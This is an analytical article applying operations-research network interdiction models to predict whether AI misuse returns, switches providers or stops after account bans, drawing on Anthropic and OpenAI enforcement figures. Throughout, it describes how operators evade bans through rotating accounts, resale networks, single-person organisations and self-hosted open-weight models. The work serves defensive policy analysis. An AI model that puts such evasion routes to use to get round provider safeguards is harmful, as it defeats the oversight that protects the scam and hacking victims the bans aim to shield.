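# Do network interdiction models predict where AI misuse goes after account bans?

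## What does an account ban do, and what counts as displacement?

An account ban ends a user's access to an online service by closing their account. Companies that offer AI models online, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), ban accounts used for fraud, hacking, covert political influence and other purposes the companies' rules forbid. The person behind a banned account may give up, open another account, or take the same work to another company's model.

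Network interdiction models come from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and logistics. They describe a contest between two parties. The interdictor removes parts of a network to reduce what passes through it. The operator tries to keep the network running and, in some versions, may add new links after the removal. In AI misuse, the interdictor is a provider or group of providers, and the operator is whoever runs the scam, the hacking campaign or the fake news sites. Whether such a model can predict where misuse goes after a ban depends first on what the ban removes and on what an observer could count as misuse moving elsewhere.

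### How a ban comes about, and how much it closes

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a procedure in which staff first detect suspicious activity through automated tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then review what the user was doing and how, and identify the user where the evidence allows. After banning the accounts involved, they share the findings with governments and other partners where relevant and use them to improve the company's filters. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page lists similar means of detection: classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden), matching against known illegal files, blocklists, user reports and human review. Depending on how severe the violation is and whether it is a repeat, OpenAI may issue a warning or limit access instead of banning the account.

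Few bans can go through all of those steps. Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, too many for investigators to review, so most bans presumably come from automated rules. Only a small minority of cases have a detailed record. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over one year, chosen because enough detail about them existed.

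A plain account ban closes the account on which the violation came to light. A linked ban closes every account that the provider can attribute to the same operator, so its reach depends on attribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies, uses "disrupted" in its weapons cases to mean "we banned every account we could link to the actor". Anthropic adds that this shut down the whole operation, which seems too strong, because in one of those cases a missile-engineering cell in Yemen had already built an offline simulation toolkit that did not rely on Claude.

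An organisation ban closes the shared workspace to which accounts belong. Anthropic banned 16 accounts and their associated organisations when it found two Iranian units building surveillance tools. An organisation ban is not necessarily broader than an account ban, since an "organisation" may be just one person. Another Iranian developer, for example, spread free accounts over 16 single-operator organisations. Anthropic may also take the milder step of putting an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account stays in good standing, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page.

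A regional block depends on a customer's location or ownership and applies before any misuse occurs. Anthropic does not support use from China, Russia or Iran, among other countries. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the block to firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions, wherever those firms operate.

An identity check ties an account to a person. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude* page. It can demand the check when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An account that passes can still be banned later. OpenAI also asks some users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible, as its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* page explains.

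### What the enforcement counts measure

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every half-year. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest total, for January to June 2026, which is nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous half-year. The older figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Overturned per 100 appeals |
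|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026, to 10.6%. Either the larger sweep caught more legitimate users or reviewers became more lenient, but we can't tell which from the totals. The 10.6% is also not an error rate for bans in general, because users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and someone who has lost a throwaway account has little reason to appeal.

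OpenAI gives no comparable total of banned accounts, although its *Trust & transparency* page reports government data requests and 126,597 child-safety reports for the same half-year. OpenAI also publishes counts of moderation actions in the European Union, but these are a poor substitute. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, and that OpenAI reports warnings to users as suspensions.

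The figure of 11.4 million bans is a poor measure of how much misuse was prevented. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches unrelated to fraud or hacking, such as being under 18 or signing up from an unsupported country. Nor does each account correspond to one operator. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Another account was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

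A more serious problem is that the count can rise because bans fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resale networks that replace each banned account with a new one; a single network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. An operator who lost an account every evening and opened another every morning would add thirty bans to the monthly total while losing very little working time, whereas an operator who gave up after the first ban would add only one.

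### Return, switch and exit

From here on, displacement means misuse that continues by another route because a ban closed the first one. It can be a *return*, in which the operator comes back to the same provider through new accounts, or a *switch*, in which the operator moves to another provider's model or to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. If the operator stops instead, that is an *exit*, which does not count as displacement.

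Resellers make it harder to tell a return from a switch. It is sensible to classify these cases by which company's model processes the requests. An operator who buys resold access to the banning provider's model has returned, even without personally opening an account there. But operators may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found one reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude and silently sent its customers' requests to a different model, so an operator could switch while believing they had returned.

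Operators can also respond in ways that a count of AI tasks does not measure. One is a change of method, where a scammer might write the messages by hand or use ordinary software. In the count, this looks like an exit, though the victims may notice no difference. Another is a change of target, where the operator keeps using a model but pursues other victims or a version of the work that attracts less attention. This can accompany a return or a switch, in which case the number of tasks may stay the same while the harm goes up or down.

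A move counts as displacement only if the ban caused it, which is easy to misjudge because many operators use several AI services from the start. In April 2026 Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the invented profiles in two weeks, while another developer's small model gave paid human workers suggested replies and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. A China-based developer of electronic-warfare software ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude and connected both to the same project. Anthropic mentions no earlier ban as the reason for either arrangement. Finding these operators on another service the day after a ban would therefore not show that the ban had moved them there.

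An increase in an operator's use of another service after a ban would be evidence of displacement. If the operator completed 20 tasks a day on a second service before the ban and 50 a day after it, at most 30 tasks a day moved there. The number could be lower because the operator's use of that service might have been growing anyway.

### A network with three routes

A network model turns these distinctions into arithmetic. A network consists of *nodes*, which are points, and *arcs*, which are one-way links between them. Something enters at a node called the *source* and leaves at a node called the *sink*. Each node or arc has a *capacity*, the most that can pass through it in a given time. Let the source be an operator who runs a scam, let the sink be the finished work, and count in misuse tasks per day. Suppose that the operator has three routes:

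- The operator's own accounts with Provider A can complete 60 tasks a day.
- A reseller offers access to Provider B's model. The operator's subscription allows 40 tasks a day, but the reseller's accounts can complete only 25 of them.
- An open-weight model on the operator's own computer can complete 15 tasks a day.

The narrower stage of the reseller's route limits it to 25 tasks a day. The *maximum flow*, the most that can pass from source to sink, is therefore 60 + 25 + 15 = 100 tasks a day.

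A *cut* is a set of nodes or arcs whose removal leaves no path from source to sink, and the *minimum cut* is the cut with the smallest total capacity. In this network a cut has to break all three routes. The reseller's route has less capacity at the reseller's accounts (25) than at the subscription (40), so the minimum cut is 60 + 25 + 15 = 100. This equals the maximum flow, as it does in every such network by a theorem from the 1950s. The minimum cut is the bottleneck, the least capacity an interdictor would have to remove to stop everything. Provider A controls only 60 of the 100. If A bans all the operator's accounts and nothing else changes, 40 tasks a day go on as before.

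Each kind of ban affects this network differently. Suppose the operator splits its 60 tasks at Provider A evenly across four accounts. Banning only the account that A first detected removes 15 tasks, while a linked ban removes all 60. A regional block or an identity check works mainly by making it harder for the operator to get new accounts. If Provider B banned the reseller's accounts, this operator would lose 25 tasks, and the reseller's other customers would be cut off too.

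The 40 remaining tasks are not displacement, because they were getting through before the ban. Suppose that a week later the operator has new accounts at Provider A that can run 30 tasks a day, and a second computer that can run 10 more. The total is now 80. Of the 60 tasks lost to the ban, 30 have returned, 10 have switched, and 20 are still lost. Interdiction models with restructuring represent these additions as new arcs that the operator chooses after seeing what the interdictor has removed.

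An operator may, however, have more access than it can use. If a person must check every task before it goes out and can manage only 70 a day, the maximum flow falls to 70, that person becomes the minimum cut, and access worth 30 tasks a day goes unused. Provider A's linked ban still removes capacity for 60 tasks a day, but the maximum flow drops only from 70 to 40. If the operator had been sending 60 tasks a day through Provider A and 10 through the other routes, those routes now carry 40, so 30 tasks a day have switched without the operator building anything new.

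### What one provider can see

Provider A cannot work out any of these totals. Its staff see 60 tasks a day stop, but they would see the same thing if the operator had quit, moved to Provider B, or come back on accounts that A had not yet connected with the old ones. Provider B's staff may see a reseller's traffic grow, but they cannot know why unless A tells them. Only the operator sees the computer that runs the open-weight model.

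Anthropic acknowledges a limit of this kind for influence operations: "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." To learn what happened next, its investigators use public sources, data from other platforms and press reports. Occasionally a provider knows about a system it can't shut off, because the operator designed that system with the provider's own model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the account and said that the ban did not affect the deployed product.

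This one-sidedness probably makes published cases overstate returns relative to switches. A return takes place on the provider's own service, where its staff have some chance of detecting it. They learn of a switch only if another company tells them, public evidence turns up, or the operator revealed the plan before the ban. Published cases will also include hardly any confirmed exits, since a provider cannot show that a former user is now doing nothing. Even the returns that Anthropic reports do not yield a rate, because it selects case studies for being notable and novel and warns that they are not typical misuse.

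## How does the interdiction model let a network rebuild?

No provider sees the whole of an operator's response to a ban, so a prediction of where the misuse goes has to rest on assumptions about what the operator wants and what it can build. Interdiction models write those assumptions down. R. Kevin Wood proposed the basic version, the *maximum-flow network interdiction problem* (MFNIP), in 1993. The interdictor moves first, with a budget that limits the removals, and chooses them with the operator's best answer in mind. The operator then sends as much flow as possible through what is left. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. (The modelling papers call the interdictor the "attacker" and the operator the "defender", which is confusing when the attacker is the police.)

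In MFNIP, the operator can reroute but cannot rebuild. In the earlier three-route example, the flow would stay at the 40 tasks a day that remained after Provider A's linked ban.

Malaviya, Rainwater and Sharkey applied MFNIP to the drug trade within a city in 2012. In their networks, drugs flow down through tiers, from each organisation's supplier through its managers, safe houses and dealers to the users. Removing a node represents an arrest. The police must arrest a certain number of people below a manager before they know enough to arrest the manager. The model runs over several periods, but arrested dealers never return and nobody replaces them.

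That last assumption is implausible for a drug market, where new dealers tend to replace those who go to prison. Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues dropped it in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking* (2023). In their version, MFNIP with restructuring (MFNIP-R), the operator can add arcs after the interdictor removes nodes. To their knowledge, no earlier maximum-flow model had allowed this.

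### The order of moves

The game starts with a set of nodes N, a set of existing arcs A, and a second set Aᴿ of arcs that do not exist yet but that the operator could add. Every node and arc has a capacity, u. Play then goes as follows:

1. The interdictor chooses which nodes to remove. The variable yᵢ is 1 if node i goes and 0 if it stays.
2. The operator sees the removals and chooses which arcs to add. The variable zᵢⱼ is 1 if the operator adds the arc from i to j, and 0 otherwise.
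3. The operator sends the largest possible flow, x, through the rebuilt network.

The interdictor solves

min over y ∈ Y of [ max over x and z ∈ Z(y) of Σ xₛᵢ ]

Here s is the source, so the sum is all the flow that leaves it. Y is the set of removal plans that the interdictor can afford, and Z(y) is the set of rebuilding plans open to the operator after removals y. The flow has to obey four rules:

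- Whatever enters a node also leaves it, except at the source and the sink.
- An existing arc carries at most its capacity: 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ.
- A node passes on at most its capacity, and nothing once the interdictor has removed it: 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ(1 − yᵢ).
- A potential arc carries nothing unless the operator adds it: 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼzᵢⱼ.

If the operator adds no arcs, every z is 0 and the problem is ordinary MFNIP. The model also brings in new people by adding arcs. A potential dealer is a node that already has links to some users but no incoming link, so no drugs reach it until it gains a link from a safe house.

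The operator's best response in the solution is calculated rather than observed. The model assumes that the operator knows the whole network and picks the best available combination of new links. A real group may overlook a good replacement, disagree about who takes over, or give up. The calculated flow is therefore an upper limit on recovery, provided that Aᴿ and Z(y) include every option the real group has. If the modeller has left an option out, the real group can recover more flow than the model calculates.

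### Who may rebuild

Much therefore depends on Z(y). Kosmas and colleagues keep track of who starts each new link. A link counts as zᵒᵘᵗ if the person above starts it, as when a safe house looks for a new dealer, and as zⁱⁿ if the person below does, as when a user looks for one. A rebuilding plan belongs to Z(y) if it meets these conditions:

- Person i starts at most lᵢ new links downwards, and person j starts at most sⱼ new links upwards. People have limited time, and every new contact is someone who might talk to the police.
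- Person i starts at most qᵢ new links downwards for each person directly below i whom the interdictor has removed: Σ zᵒᵘᵗᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢ Σ yₕ, where h runs over the people directly below i. The same rule applies upwards, with the people directly above.
- Nobody adds the same link twice: zⁱⁿᵢⱼ + zᵒᵘᵗᵢⱼ ≤ 1.
- The whole network spends at most r on rebuilding: Σ aᵢⱼ(zⁱⁿᵢⱼ + zᵒᵘᵗᵢⱼ) ≤ r, where aᵢⱼ is the cost of the link from i to j.

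Under the second condition, a person may add no contacts if the interdictor has removed none of their direct contacts, because the right-hand side is then zero. A dealer with drugs to spare may not approach a new customer until an old one disappears. Kosmas and colleagues defend this rule as a description of a closed market, in which dealers avoid strangers unless they have to deal with them. In their tests the operator rarely used up the overall budget r, so this neighbour rule was mostly what limited rebuilding.

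The model also has two looser versions. In one, the network can recruit outsiders as users, dealers or safe houses. In the other, called organisational restructuring, only members who have lost the person they worked for can be promoted, by linking to someone two tiers up, or join a rival organisation.

The interdictor has constraints too. Removing person i uses cᵢ of a total budget b. The constraint τᵢyᵢ ≤ Σ yⱼ, carried over from Malaviya and colleagues, makes the interdictor work up from the bottom, removing at least τᵢ of the people directly below i before removing i.

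### A removal that raises the flow

Removing someone from a network can increase its flow if the operator can then rebuild. Kosmas and colleagues show this with three dealers and a handful of users, including two with a capacity of 4 and two with a capacity of 7. The interdictor can remove one user, and the operator can add one link. The following layout reproduces their results, using illustrative capacities for the dealers.

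The middle dealer can handle 10 units and sells to the two users with capacity 4 each. The left and right dealers can handle only 2 units each, and each sells to one user with capacity 7. The original flow is 2 + 8 + 2 = 12.

| User removed | Flow before rebuilding | Flow after the best rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| One with capacity 4 | 8 | 13 |
| One with capacity 7 | 10 | 10 |

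An interdictor using MFNIP removes a user with capacity 4 from the middle column, since that cuts the flow by 4 instead of 2. But the middle dealer has now lost a customer and may look for another. The left dealer's user buys only 2 units and could take 7, so the middle dealer sells that user the other 5, and the total flow ends up 1 unit higher than before the removal.

Removing a user with capacity 7 works better. The dealer who loses that customer may approach one of the users with capacity 4, but both already buy all they can, so the flow stays at 10. If the interdictor could reach only the users with capacity 4, the best plan would be to remove nobody.

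The increase depends on the neighbour rule. The middle dealer had 2 spare units from the start, and selling them to the left dealer's user would have made the original flow 14. The rule forbade that link until the interdictor removed one of the middle dealer's own customers. If the link had been allowed from the start, the same removal would have lowered the flow from 14 to 13. A removal can increase flow in this way only if the operator had left a useful link unmade until something disrupted the network. That is possible, since people stick with arrangements that work, but in the model it is an assumption without supporting evidence.

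The size of the replacement also matters. Kosmas and colleagues note that if the users with capacity 7 had a capacity of 5 instead, rebuilding would recover only 3 units. The flow would then end at 11, a net fall of 1.

### New links and the minimum cut

The minimum cut explains which new links can raise the flow above its original level. We build an auxiliary network D from the original maximum flow. For every original arc from i to j, D has an arc from i to j if the flow is below capacity, because more could go that way. D also has an arc from j to i if the flow is above zero, because some of it could be redirected. A node with a capacity becomes two nodes joined by an arc of that capacity.

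Let U be the set of nodes reachable from the source s in D, and let Ū be the remaining nodes. The sink t is in Ū, because a path from s to t in D would mean that the flow could still increase. The edges from U to Ū form a minimum cut, and each is filled to capacity.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kosmas and colleagues prove three lemmas about adding an arc (i, j):

- Lemma 1: if i is in Ū, adding (i, j) will not increase the value of the flow.
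- Lemma 2: if i and j are both in U, adding (i, j) will not increase the value of the flow.
- Lemma 3: if i is in U and j is in Ū, and D has no path from j to t, adding (i, j) will not increase the value of the flow.

In Lemma 1, the new arc starts beyond the bottleneck, where no additional flow can arrive. In Lemma 2, it starts and ends before the bottleneck, so it adds another route to a bottleneck that is already full. In Lemma 3, it bypasses the bottleneck but ends at a point from which no additional flow can continue.

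In the later version, Kosmas and colleagues turn these into Conditions 1, 2 and 3 of a single lemma. They also add the converse, that if adding an arc will not increase the flow, the arc must satisfy one of the conditions. Adding an arc that crosses the minimum cut and has a path to the sink therefore always increases the flow in the original network.

Theorem 1 extends the result to several arcs at once. Let I be the set of arcs that the removals allow the operator to add, and suppose that every arc in I satisfies one of the three conditions. The theorem has two parts:

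1. If all arcs in I satisfy Condition 1 or Condition 2, the value of the flow will not increase.
2. If an arc (i, j) in I satisfies Condition 3, and no subset J of I would complete a path from s to t in D that includes (i, j), the value of the flow will not increase.

The second part is there because two new arcs can be useful together even when neither is useful alone. One may cross the bottleneck into a dead end, and the other may lead from that dead end to the sink. The earlier version of the theorem excluded only a second arc that began where the first one ended. It missed the case where an existing arc connects the two new ones, which the later wording covers.

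In the example, the minimum cut consists of the left and right dealers, with capacity 2 each, and the two users with capacity 4, for a total of 12. The middle dealer is on the source side and has capacity to spare. The left dealer's user is on the sink side and can buy more. A link from the middle dealer to this user therefore crosses the cut and leads to the sink, and it satisfies none of the conditions. A link from the left dealer to a user with capacity 4 satisfies Condition 1, because the left dealer is already selling all they can.

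### Does arresting dealers and users achieve little?

Malaviya and colleagues found that the minimum cut in city drug networks tends to lie between dealers and users. Kosmas and colleagues infer from this finding and the theorem that removals at this level "will not impact the overall prevalence of drug trafficking". They add that this "mathematically confirms" what criminologists had argued.

The theorem gives sufficient conditions for the flow after rebuilding to be no higher than the flow before the removal. This does not establish the policy conclusion, which requires that the flow after rebuilding not be much lower than before.

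The theorem can hold whether the lost flow never returns or returns in full. When the interdictor removes a user with capacity 7 in the example above, the flow falls from 12 to 10 and stays there. In a second case, a supplier has two safe houses that can each handle 10 units. Only the first serves a certain dealer, whose customers buy 4 units in total. When the police close the first safe house, the dealer turns to the second. This new link joins two nodes on the source side of the bottleneck, so it satisfies Condition 2 and the theorem applies, but the flow returns to 4, its level before the closure.

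Removals achieve little only if replacements exist, the people who lost a contact can reach them, and the replacements have enough capacity to make up the loss. The paper's abstract limits its claim to cases where "replacing the disrupted participants is easy", but the policy passage omits this condition. The converse in the later lemma helps a little, because it shows that a new link across the minimum cut can carry additional flow, though not how much. The conclusion may well be right about drug markets, but if so, that is because of evidence from criminology that dealers are easy to replace, which the model takes as an input.

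### How the model is solved

MFNIP-R is hard to solve because each removal plan allows its own set of rebuilding plans, and there are far too many of both to check one by one. Kosmas and colleagues use a method called *column-and-constraint generation*, which starts with a short list of rebuilding plans. The algorithm first finds the removals that would leave the least flow if the operator had to choose from the list. The operator has more choices than that, so this flow is a lower bound on the true answer. The algorithm then fixes those removals and computes the operator's best response among all the rebuilding plans they allow. The interdictor can hold the flow to this level, so it is an upper bound. The algorithm adds the new response to the list and repeats the two steps until the bounds meet. In the first step, it replaces each maximum flow with the minimum cut, which has the same value,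 and this turns the problem into a single minimisation.

The algorithm by Kosmas and colleagues improves on earlier methods by using the parts of old plans that still work. Suppose a plan on the list adds two links, and a new set of removals makes only one of them possible. An earlier algorithm, by Yue and colleagues, would ignore the whole plan. Kosmas and colleagues keep the link that is still possible, since any part of an allowed plan is also allowed. In their example, this raises the lower bound from 31 to 34. With recruitment allowed, the new algorithm solved 47 of 50 test problems within two hours on a laptop, and the earlier one solved 9.

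### How much flow survives

The tests covered 250 problems, combining five networks, ten interdictor budgets and five sets of rules. Kosmas and colleagues generated all five networks synthetically, using Malaviya and colleagues' procedure. Each network had 200 users, six tiers, about 260 nodes, about 900 existing links and just under 130 potential links in the basic version. Each person could start at most one new link upwards and one downwards, and the network could add at most six in total. In the version with recruitment, the pool of outsiders was 20% of the existing number of users, dealers and safe houses.

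The table shows the total flow in the five networks after the interdictor's best removals and the operator's best rebuilding, as a percentage of the original flow. The last two columns come from tests in which the interdictor had to remove someone from the top two tiers of the two largest organisations.

| Interdictor's budget | Basic rules | Recruitment allowed | Leaders must go | Leaders must go, organisational restructuring allowed |
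|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51% | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| 80 | 36% | 44% | 44% | 51% |
| 100 | 21% | 30% | 26% | 34% |
| 120 | 10% | 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 140 | 2% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

(At a budget of 120 with recruitment, the algorithm ran out of time on one of the five networks, so that figure may be slightly too high.)

These figures seem to conflict with the claim that removing low-level members achieves little. The best removals were mostly in the bottom three tiers, among users, dealers and safe houses, yet a budget of 100 cut the flow by 70% even with recruitment allowed. Replacement was evidently not easy in these tests, which allowed only six new links and a small pool of recruits. The flow might have recovered much further under looser limits, which is another reason to focus on measuring how easily members are replaced.

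Kosmas and colleagues suspect that lasting damage requires removing people higher up. The tests neither support nor refute this. Forcing the interdictor to remove leaders left more flow, 44% instead of 36% at a budget of 80, but an added requirement can never improve the interdictor's best result. Removing leaders also used more of the budget, because the interdictor had to remove people below them first. And the model ends after the operator rebuilds once, so it would not show any advantage of removing someone who takes years to replace.

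Kosmas and colleagues also measured what happens when the interdictor ignores rebuilding. For each problem, they made MFNIP's removals and then let the operator rebuild. The flow ended up higher than under MFNIP-R's removals, as expected, since MFNIP-R finds the lowest flow possible after rebuilding. In most of the problems, the flow under MFNIP-R's removals exceeded MFNIP's forecast by less than half as much as the flow under MFNIP's own removals did. For example, if MFNIP forecast a flow of 20 and rebuilding raised it to 40, planning for the rebuilding would usually have kept it below 30.

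A bigger budget did not always help an interdictor who ignored rebuilding. In the network whose results Kosmas and colleagues plot, with organisational restructuring allowed, MFNIP's plan for a budget of 140 left more flow after rebuilding than its plan for 130. The plan for 140 cut more flow at first, but it also allowed a different set of new links, which restored more flow than the extra budget had removed.

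Recruitment clearly made interdiction less effective. Under the basic rules, a budget of 90 left 28% of the flow, but when the network could recruit, a budget of 100 left 30%. Preventing recruitment was therefore worth slightly more than 10 units of the interdictor's budget. Organisational restructuring made almost no difference unless the interdictor had to remove leaders, because otherwise it rarely removed anyone senior enough to trigger a promotion.

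### Rebuilding over several periods

A model with a single round of removal and rebuilding does not account for time. *Multi-Period Max Flow Network Interdiction with Restructuring for Disrupting Domestic Sex Trafficking* (Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to several periods and applies it to sex trafficking within the United States. *Integer Optimization for the Understanding and Disruption of Illicit Networks* (Kosmas, 2022) defines flow in this setting as a trafficker's ability to control victims, so the maximum flow is the number of people whom traffickers exploit at a given moment. A removal can be the arrest of a trafficker, or a service such as housing or health care that helps a victim leave.

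In the multi-period model, the interdictor sets a schedule of removals before the first period, and the operator responds with a schedule of new links. The operator can therefore prepare for a removal before it happens, but neither side revises its schedule once the first period begins. Kosmas and colleagues compare removals spread over time with removals made all at once at the start, and also try a variant with two cooperating interdictors.

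Kosmas and colleagues' main finding is that preventing the recruitment of new victims may matter as much as removing people already in the network. A trafficker who loses one victim may recruit another, and earlier researchers had warned that helping individual victims leave could even increase the total number of people trafficked. Kosmas and colleagues still regard helping people leave as an ethical duty, and they recommend combining it with measures that make recruitment harder.

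These networks are also synthetic, but they have a firmer basis than the drug networks because the program that generates them uses police case files, interviews with experts and advice from a group that includes survivors of trafficking. Realistic starting networks do not show how traffickers rebuild after a disruption, and the papers do not compare the model's predicted response with a real one. Agent-based models, such as Magliocca and colleagues' simulation of cocaine smugglers, model adaptation differently.

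The interdictor in both models also knows every member, link and capacity before making the first move, and every link the operator could add. Police investigating a trafficking network know much less at the start and learn more as they go. Kosmas and colleagues identify how to choose removals while still learning what the network looks like as a problem for future research.

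## What does the model predict when the network is a set of AI services?

The networks in the drug and trafficking papers consist of people who pass something down a chain. An operator's network of AI services is shallower, because a task usually goes to one model and comes back finished. The elements of MFNIP-R carry over with new meanings:

| Element of the model | Meaning for AI services |
|---|---|
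| Source | The operator's work: the tasks ready for a model each day |
| Nodes | Pools of accounts, resellers, self-hosted models |
| Capacity | Tasks a day that usage limits, money or hardware allow |
| Interdictor | A provider, or several acting together |
| Potential arcs | Routes the operator could open but has not |
| Restructuring budget | Money, identities, time and engineering skill |
| Flow into the sink | Misuse tasks completed per day |

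In the drug model, police with a large enough budget can remove almost anyone. An AI provider can remove only accounts on its own service, and no provider can remove an AI model that runs on the operator's own computer. The set Y of possible removals therefore depends on which providers act.

The restructuring budget also needs to change, because Kosmas and colleagues give the network one overall limit, r, and an operator with plenty of money may have no engineer. A separate limit for each resource m would fit better: Σ aᵐᵢⱼzᵢⱼ ≤ rᵐ, where aᵐᵢⱼ is the amount of resource m that the new route uses. New accounts mainly use up identities and payment methods, while self-hosting uses up hardware and engineering time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing AI agents to the people who run them, gives avoiding that burden as one reason operators rely on hosted models. *Benchmarking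 Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain, for instance through identity or payment checks. In the model, this raises aᵐᵢⱼ for new accounts but not for self-hosting.

Capacities are hard to measure, even for the provider, because use before a ban gives only a lower limit on what a route can carry. According to Anthropic's figures in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the accounts it attributed to Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Use peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If the activity lasted all three months, the average was only about 1.6 million a day, so the accounts may have had a lot of unused capacity on an ordinary day.

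### One ban, worked through

Suppose an operator has 100 tasks a day. A pool of accounts with Provider A, called A1, can complete 60 of them, and accounts with Provider B can complete 30. The maximum flow is 90, so 10 tasks go undone each day. The operator could add two more routes. A second pool of accounts with Provider A, called A2, would complete 40 tasks a day, and an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, called O, would complete 50.

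Provider A now bans A1. If the operator adds nothing, the flow falls to 30. An operator who can add only one new route picks O, because it raises the flow to 30 + 50 = 80, while the other route would raise it to 30 + 40 = 70. The *displacement ratio* is the flow regained by rebuilding, divided by the flow the ban would have removed if the operator had not rebuilt. Here it is 50/60, or 83%. An operator who can add both routes has capacity for 120 tasks but only 100 to do, so the flow is 100 and the ratio is 70/60, or 117%.

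If Provider A also closes A2 through a linked ban, only O is left to add and the flow is 80. If Provider B closes its accounts too, the flow falls to 50. The two providers cannot reduce the flow further because neither controls O.

These figures assume the open-weight model does the work as well as the hosted ones. Suppose instead that it completes only half the tasks it receives and that the operator tries each task once.

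| Routes closed | Routes added | Flow if O completes every task | Flow if O completes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 | 90 |
| A1 | None | 30 | 30 |
| A1 | Best one | 80 (adds O) | 70 (adds A2) |
| A1 | Both | 100 | 85 |
| A1 and A2 | O | 80 | 55 |
| A1, A2 and B | O | 50 | 25 |

The flow is 85 because B and A2 take 70 of the 100 tasks and O completes 15 of the remaining 30. If the operator could resend failed tasks to O, using O's full capacity of 50 attempts a day, the flow would be 95. This version is no longer strictly MFNIP-R, which requires that whatever enters a node also leaves it. It needs a multiplier of one half on the arc out of O, which makes it a generalised flow.

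The lower success rate changes the operator's first choice from O to A2, which changes the value of the linked ban. When O completes half its tasks, closing A2 cuts the flow from 70 to 55. When O is as good as the hosted models, closing A2 achieves nothing, because an operator with one route to add would choose O anyway. The 50% success rate is only an illustration, and it is too low for some work. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a test of nine AI agents that operate phones, found small open-source agents about as successful at misuse tasks as commercial models.

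### When the bottleneck is the operator's own workload

If the same operator has only 40 tasks a day, the flow before the ban is 40, even though A1 and B have capacity for 90. After Provider A bans A1, B can still do 30, and adding either A2 or O brings the flow back to 40. Closing A2 and B as well would still leave the flow at 40, provided that O completes every task, because O alone has capacity for 50.

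The minimum cut in this case is the workload. Every new route starts downstream of it, so by Kosmas and colleagues' first lemma, no new route can raise the flow above 40. If O completed only half its tasks, closing A1, A2 and B would reduce the flow to 20, so the quality of the substitute matters even to a small operator.

Many scams probably resemble the 40-task case, because a person can only answer so many victims or move so much money in a day. Collecting millions of a model's answers is closer to the 100-task case, because the amount of access limits how many someone can collect.

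### Can a ban increase misuse?

In the example, a ban followed by two new routes raised the flow from 90 to 100. As in the example with three dealers, this could happen only because the operator had not made useful links before the ban. With A1 and B still running, adding either A2 or O would have brought the flow to 100. An operator able to add both routes beforehand would already be at 100, and no ban could raise the flow.

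The same argument works for any network if the operator has the same set of rebuilding plans, Z, with or without a ban. Every combination of new routes and flows that is possible after the ban was also possible before it, when the operator still had the banned accounts, so the best flow after the ban cannot exceed the best flow before it. Kosmas and colleagues mention this case, Z(y) = Z, only to note that their algorithm then reduces to an older one. Their own networks follow the neighbour rule, so the operator cannot build anything before the first removal, and a removal can make an improvement possible.

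That rule doesn't suit AI accounts, because providers sell to strangers all the time and people can open a new account without losing an old one. Operators also spread their work across services before anyone bans them. *Who Owns This Agent?* cites a lone operator who combined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. A fixed Z is the better default for accounts, and it implies that a ban will not raise the flow.

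Set-up costs can create an exception. Let k be the cost of setting up a route, spread over the time the operator expects to use it and measured in tasks per day. Before the ban, a new route would gain the operator only 10 tasks a day, so it is worth adding only if k is below 10. After the ban, adding O gains the operator 50 tasks a day, and adding A2 as well gains another 20.

| Set-up cost per route (k) | Flow before the ban | Flow after the ban and rebuilding |
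|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 to 20 | 90 | 100 |
| 20 to 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Above 50 | 90 | 30 |

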